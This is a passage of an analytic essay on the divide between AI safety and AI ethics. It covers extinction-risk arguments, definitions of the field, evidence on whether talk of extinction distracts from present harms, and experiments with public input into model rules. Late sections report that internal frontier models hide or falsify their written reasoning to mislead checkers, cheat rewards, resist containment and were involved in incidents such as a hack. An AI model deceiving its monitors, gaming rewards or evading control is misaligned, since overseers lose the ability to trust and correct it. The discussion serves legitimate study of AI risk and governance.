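These results suggest that consulting the public changes the rules and doesn't have to make the model worse. But members of the audience doubted that a leading AI company could give its own rules democratic legitimacy, especially when its researchers turned the discussions into rules. Requiring broad agreement may also favour majorities, and many participants thought this stage of training came too late in a model's development. Marie-Therese Png of Oxford objected to the national scale of most such efforts. The industry relies on cheap labour in poorer countries, where people have little say over the resulting systems, though Png admitted it was unclear who could speak for them. According to *Toward a More Expansive Perspective on AI Safety*, from Stanford's McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society, Lazar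 and other participants were soon planning more events to build the field.

*Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* (Curtis, Iyer and colleagues, 2024) cites the editorial for the idea that AI systems are embedded in larger social ones. Most of the discussions behind the agenda took place at a workshop run by Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Stuart Russell founded, so the editorial's language had reached people who work on alignment. The agenda's 15 proposals include better ways to interpret what a model is doing, laws on who is liable when AI causes harm, support for whistleblowers, and studies of AI accidents in their social context. Curtis and colleagues also warn against "democracy washing" and want public deliberation to have real power over decisions. But they excluded ideas that didn't involve new research, such as creating public institutions or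 changing how companies are structured. That is reasonable for a research agenda, but it omits much of what a reader who agreed with the editorial would want to do first.

David Krueger of the University of Montreal, a contributor to the agenda, thinks extinction may be more likely than not and denies that engineering alone can prevent it. In a December 2023 talk, *Sociotechnical AI safety*, Krueger argued that even solving alignment wouldn't be enough. A very powerful AI that faithfully served its developer would concentrate power, and one that faithfully served every user might lead to something like anarchy. Krueger also argued that partial success is dangerous. Nobody has much reason to release a badly aligned system, because it isn't useful, but as alignment improves, the system becomes profitable before it becomes trustworthy.

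Krueger also imagined a system that would earn its owner a billion dollars but had a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. With about eight billion people alive, that risk amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, and everyone shares it while the owner keeps the money. If companies took a million such gambles independently, the chance that at least one caused extinction would be 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 63%. Technical work can lower the risk of each gamble, but it doesn't give the owner a reason to turn one down. Krueger thought researchers in AI ethics had relevant expertise here, and that nobody in the safety community understood them very well.

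Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who also fears extinction, applies similar reasoning to safety research. Whether a technical advance makes people safer depends on who uses it. Someone can order an obedient AI to help build a dangerous successor, and tools for understanding one model also help a company develop the next one faster. Critch argues that technical researchers therefore can't avoid making judgements about society. Work on obedience may still help on balance if uncontrollable AI is a bigger danger than AI that obeys the wrong people, but deciding whether it is requires such a judgement.

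People who agree about method still disagree about priorities. Krueger (2026), in *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*, calls for an international ban on developing more powerful AI and says other efforts at resilience are "meaningless if humanity goes extinct". But those efforts would still have been worth something to the people they helped before then, and would be worth a great deal if extinction never came.

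### A definition that includes everyone

*What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini 2025) proposes a definition that would bring both sides into one field: a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI systems. Work on bias and work on extinction therefore both count. Jacqueline Harding co-wrote the report on the Stanford workshop, and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini worked on the research agenda. They build on the editorial's position, citing it as an earlier proposal to widen the field, and thank Lazar for detailed comments.

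They compare their definition with two narrower ones, which restrict AI safety to catastrophic risks from future systems or to the methods of safety engineering. Both, they say, would arbitrarily exclude work that everyone regards as central. Most technical safety research consists of experiments on present models, and it often applies equally to small and large harms. For example, a language model produces both hate speech and bomb instructions because of the text it learned from. Safety engineering has no precedent for machines that pursue their own goals, so limiting the field to its methods would exclude much of the theoretical work on such machines.

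Harding and Kirk-Giannini also argue that their definition would reduce harm. They imagine a research community that chooses projects only by how much harm each is likely to prevent, and say that a community that first rules out some projects is likely to do worse. This is almost arithmetic, since the best project on a shortened list can't beat the best on the full list. But the argument assumes that the community can tell which projects are best, and that a single field has to do everything. A cancer institute does no harm by ignoring road accidents if somebody else is studying them. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply, in effect, that the label matters because governments and funders turn to people who carry it. That is a claim about where money and attention go, which they can't establish by defining a term.

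The definition also doesn't determine what should come first. Suppose one project would certainly prevent 500 deaths from bad medical advice, and another would cut the chance of extinction by one in ten million. The second would prevent 800 expected deaths among people now alive, so it should come first. If it cut the chance by only one in a hundred million, it would prevent 80, and the first project should take priority. Nobody can measure probabilities this small, and counting future generations would change the answer. Harding and Kirk-Giannini accept that catastrophic risk should have priority if work on it prevents more harm, though they suspect that such work doesn't. Krueger could accept their definition and still make a ban on more powerful AI the top priority.

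The definition would still change how the field is organized. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want AI companies to stop having separate ethics and safety teams, and researchers on both kinds of harm to publish in the same places. But a broad label also has drawbacks, as Krueger explains in *Alignment and safety part one*, a short history of the term. Around 2015, people worried about extinction adopted the phrase "AI safety", which also covered problems like preventing crashes in self-driving cars, to make their concern more respectable. Later, some of them began to say "existential safety" because the broader phrase had diluted their meaning. More recently, the Trump administration and technology interests have associated AI safety with "wokeness". Because the label covers so many concerns, they have been able to use this association to dismiss worries about unemployment and extinction as well.

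The definition also leaves out questions about power and legitimacy, which matter to Lazar and Nelson. Harding and Kirk-Giannini cite Lazar's work on these questions and say they are not naturally about reducing harm. Research on a company's growing power can count as AI safety if that power does damage, but whether the company has a right to it is a separate question. The two authors also say that safety research mostly takes for granted which outcomes are harmful. So a definition designed to include Lazar and Nelson's concerns puts the question in their title outside AI safety, which is close to what Chen warned would happen.

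## Where the sides part, and what the evidence shows

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Harding and Kirk-Giannini's case for a single field and the distraction claim both depend on where money and attention go. There is now good evidence about the public's attention. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read five about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or five about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the writing style the same across topics. Participants then judged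 whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were, or how large their impact would be.

Reading about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. It didn't consistently make them worry less about immediate harms. In the first experiment, they rated AI as slightly more capable of causing those too. In the second, they rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which does look like distraction. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, and with so many tests some differences will look striking by chance. When they corrected for this, the drop narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.051). The third and largest experiment found a rise of 0.11 points, which could easily be chance. Its 95% confidence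 interval runs from roughly −0.2 to 0.4, so it gives little support to a drop as large as the one in the second experiment.

These experiments measured opinions just after people had read a few headlines, and years of news coverage might have a different effect. Participants could also rate every risk as worrying, whereas a legislature has to choose what to debate. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts the result as evidence against a simple distraction effect on individuals, but notes that it does not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Most people who make the distraction claim care more about those. According to UCLA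 DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, familiar stories about AI help determine how governments fund research and how policymakers picture the future. The stories could have these effects without changing public opinion.

Evidence about money and lawmakers is thinner and mostly dates from 2023. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, after the extinction statement, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, almost four times as much per year. That November, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on current harms. President Biden's October executive order on AI covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. Britain's summit is the best example on the other side. Three of its four roundtables on risk were about subjects related to extinction, and one covered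 democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organisers said that national governments and other international processes were already dealing with present harms.

This evidence doesn't show what would have happened without the talk of extinction. Funding for work on present harms might have grown even faster, since ChatGPT had made all AI issues more prominent. Foundations that already cared about discrimination are also the least likely to move money away from it, so government research budgets and company team staffing would be a better test.

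*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) points out that for the distraction claim to hold, talk of extinction has to cause some change, such as more investment in AI, and that change has to draw effort away from present harms. The paper's simpler explanation for the investment is that ChatGPT attracted investors and also made people worry about where AI was heading. It takes more seriously one route to distraction, in which technology executives resist regulation and promote self-regulation. So the distraction claim looks mostly wrong about public opinion. It is unproven for institutions, and whether it holds there probably depends on who is talking about extinction.

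### Is the safety field narrow?

Whether the technical agenda that Lazar and Nelson criticised was narrow depends partly on whose work counts as AI safety. Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues began with the community that Ahmed described at the Stanford workshop. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, they imagine a computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence* (Nick Bostrom's book about the dangers of advanced AI), takes a job building language models and then spends evenings reading safety papers on the community's forums. Money was also important to the community. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried committed large sums through the FTX Future Fund, which closed within a year when his exchange went bankrupt. The community survived the loss of that funding, and Ahmed and colleagues argue that it keeps its influence because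 its members work throughout industry, universities and policy organisations.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, reviewed the research literature and found that AI safety covers much more than existential risk. They searched two academic databases for papers that combined terms for AI with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", and added others by following references from 11 influential papers. They kept 383 of nearly 2,800 results. The largest group dealt with noisy data and unusual inputs, such as a classifier that fails when its training examples are mislabelled. The few papers directly about existential risk fell into the smallest of the eight categories, undesirable behaviour. They conclude that AI safety research is a natural extension of older engineering work on the safety of aircraft, medicines and power stations.

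Both studies can be right. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's search ended on 1 November 2023 and left out the forums where much of the community Ahmed describes develops its ideas. Their review also counted people working on robust classifiers who may never have considered themselves in the same field as Bostrom. The review is good evidence that AI safety is not only about extinction. It does much less to answer Lazar and Nelson's complaint that the agenda was too technical, because a field can study many dangers and still look almost entirely for technical solutions. The most common kinds of work in the review were new algorithms and simulations of AI agents, and Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh themselves say that what a sociotechnical approach would mean for safety research needs more study.

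A larger comparison suggests that AI ethics and AI safety research are converging. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared 1,770 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences with 1,780 safety papers, many of them from AI companies and specialist research groups. Words such as "injustice" and "recourse" were distinctive of the ethics papers, and "catastrophic" and "backdoor" of the safety papers. The two sets grew more alike over the years, mainly because safety papers became more like the average ethics paper. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that some of this may only reflect more people writing with the same AI tools.

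Ethics and safety researchers can also study the same problem with different aims. Both worry that nobody can see how AI systems reach their decisions. Ethics researchers tend to want an explanation that a rejected loan applicant could act on, while safety researchers want to understand a model's internal workings well enough to monitor and control it. An explanation that satisfies one group could easily be useless to the other.

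Safety and ethics researchers have mixed less than their subjects have. Roytburg and Miller, in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, mapped who wrote papers with whom at 12 conferences from 2020 to 2025. In their network, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within safety or within ethics. If the researchers who worked purely on safety or purely on ethics had paired off at random, about half the pairs would have come from the same side. Just 5% of the 6,442 papers accounted for more than 85% of the links between the two fields.

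The divide is real, but it is hard to say how unusual it is, because specialists in most subjects mainly write with each other. Roytburg and Miller also sorted papers by keyword, and by their count 51% of authors with at least two papers had worked on both subjects to some extent. This makes the camps look less separate than the headline figure does.

### Does public input change a model?

Nelson says that society is still negotiating what it wants from AI. A company might reply that it can simply ask people. The most complete attempt so far is the project that Ganguli described at the Stanford workshop, which Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) report in *Collective Constitutional AI*. They recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population by age, gender, income and region. The participants proposed 1,127 statements about how a chatbot should behave and cast 38,252 votes on each other's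 statements. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and anything they thought a set of written principles couldn't achieve, which left 275 statements.

To choose between these statements, they used the votes to sort participants into two groups of like-minded people. A statement's score was the share of one group that agreed with it multiplied by the share of the other, and it needed about 0.72 to be included. The larger group was nearly twice the size of the smaller, so if 95% of the larger group and 40% of the smaller agreed with a statement, about three-quarters of all participants would agree with it. But its score would be 0.95 × 0.40, or 0.38, so it would be left out.

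*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is still a kind of majority rule. The scoring protects a large minority, as the example shows, but not a small one. If only 3% of people hold a view, they are unlikely to form a group of their own and can lose every vote.

About half the ideas in the public's rules also appeared in Anthropic's. The public put more weight on objectivity and on making answers accessible, including to people with disabilities. Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their rules. The models scored almost the same on a test of general knowledge (72.3% for the public's rules and 72.4% for Anthropic's) and on school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%). The public's model showed less bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test. Human raters found the two about equally helpful but slightly preferred Anthropic's model for harmlessness.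 Its lead of 22 points, on a scale like chess ratings, means it would win about 53% of comparisons. Asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained the evidence that it was real, while Anthropic's model declined to answer.

So public input can change how a model behaves. The experiment provides less evidence about whether the public got what it asked for, because Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of whether either model followed its rules. They also made many of the decisions themselves. They wrote the 21 statements that started the voting, capped the public's rules at 95 ideas to match Anthropic's, and left the model to resolve conflicts between rules. They removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no way to report anything. That was sensible at the time, but the public never got to decide a question that matters a great deal once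 AI agents can send email.

Google DeepMind's focus groups gave people more time to talk. For *STELA*, Bergman, Marchal and colleagues (2024) held eight 90-minute discussions with 44 people, in separate groups for women, Latino, African American and Southeast Asian participants. One group discussed a chatbot that told a software engineer from rural Southeast Asia that they would probably qualify for a scholarship, then said that their five years in industry ruled them out. A participant thought the chatbot should have said it couldn't tell and sent the user to somebody who could. Bergman and colleagues turned such comments into 38 rules and compared them with the published rules for three developers' models. About a fifth of the entries in their classification of the participants' rules were about impartiality, compared with none for Anthropic's Claude or Meta's Llama 2 and one for DeepMind's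 own Sparrow.

Two very different exercises both found people asking for more impartiality than developers had written down. But the DeepMind researchers had picked conversations that might offend the participants' own group, so bias was likely to come up. Existential risk, which Claude's rules mention, never came up. DeepMind employees also wrote the rules from their notes, although outside experts checked the wording. The study didn't train a model on those rules.

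Later work has mostly improved how people are asked for their views. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that more than 1,000 people around the world largely agreed with the company's document on how its models should behave, and that OpenAI made some changes where they disagreed. In a follow-up, OpenAI let people write their own criteria for a good answer, but each person rated only their own criteria, so the ratings can't show whether anyone else shared them.

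Another weakness is that companies often train models on the choices of whoever signed up to compare answers. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) replaces those people with panels chosen by lottery to match the population. The paper acknowledges that this match does not give the panels full democratic legitimacy, since people of the same age and race can hold very different values. *Living constitutions* (2026) proposes that people keep revising the rules for models under national control. That fits the case for continuing oversight better than a single survey does, but the paper reports no trial of it.

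All these methods concern how a model should behave. They don't let the public decide whether a company should build or release the model, which is what Lazar and Pascal meant by control.

### Did Lazar and colleagues have the timing right?

The May 2023 essay suggested that runaway AI was some way off and would need a scientific advance that nobody could yet foresee. Three and a half years later, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many people at both companies no longer believed they could safely release their strongest models. More than two dozen sources described models that were difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some sources thought researchers could solve the problem, and others wanted companies to stop training new models.

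The sources also said that researchers used to catch bad behaviour partly by having a model write out its reasoning before it acted, but that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide that reasoning or write a version that misleads the checkers. Mills also blames reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, because more capable models get better at earning the reward by cheating. Researchers were already using this method in 2023, so the danger seems to have come at least partly from pushing familiar techniques further.

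Anonymous sources are weaker evidence than test results, and the most worried employees are probably the most likely to talk to a reporter. Mills also reports that the internal models do not yet far surpass human intellect in virtually every field. But the companies' public statements raise similar concerns. Anthropic's alignment lead wrote in September that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe", and a spokesperson told Mills that the hardest safety work was still ahead. It no longer makes sense to treat loss of control as a distant problem, and Lazar has stopped doing so.

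This badly weakens some of the original arguments. If there is little time, "use the time on present harms" is poor advice. Lazar's Hong Kong argument, that people can't yet understand systems that don't exist, doesn't apply to systems that companies are already testing. The prediction that rogue humans would come well before rogue AI also looks weaker. Mills blames unreleased models for some of the industry's most shocking safety incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. A criminal outside the company would not normally have access to an unreleased model. People may still have used AI for serious attacks earlier, so the predicted order could be right, but the gap was too short to plan around.

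The essay's challenge to executives to shut down their data centres has become more pressing. It was easy to dismiss when most signatories seemed to expect the danger much later, but now some people inside the companies are asking whether to train new models at all.

The claims about scope, method and authority don't depend on when AGI arrives. Misread medical advice from a chatbot and unfair lending models are problems whether AGI is two years away or fifty. The claim about method gains some support from employees who told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety, which is a problem of incentives. But the hidden reasoning is a problem for anyone who hopes to rely mainly on institutions, because a model's misleading account of itself can fool an independent auditor just as it can fool a company's own staff. Strong oversight therefore depends on technical research that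 doesn't yet exist.

### Who decides about unreleased models

The companies are now debating whether to keep their most powerful future models for internal use. Some people see this as a solution, with outsiders getting access only through particular products for business, science or mathematics. But Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". A model that helps to write a company's code or design its successor can do damage even if nobody outside the company uses it.

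Keeping a model inside the company would also make the editorial's question, "AI safety on whose terms?", harder to answer democratically. Researchers can test a released model, journalists can report on it and people can complain. If the model stays internal, the company can define the risks, run the tests and judge the results, and outsiders may depend on what employees are willing to tell a reporter. A survey about how a chatbot should talk to its users has little bearing on a model used only inside the company.

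The companies do accept some limits. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it had delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security. Sam Altman has backed a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist for industry-wide limits on AI development, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written about controlling the pace. Such limits would help with the prisoner's dilemma that made it so hard for one company to stop alone. They would not by themselves give the public a say, because the people proposing them run the companies that the limits would bind.
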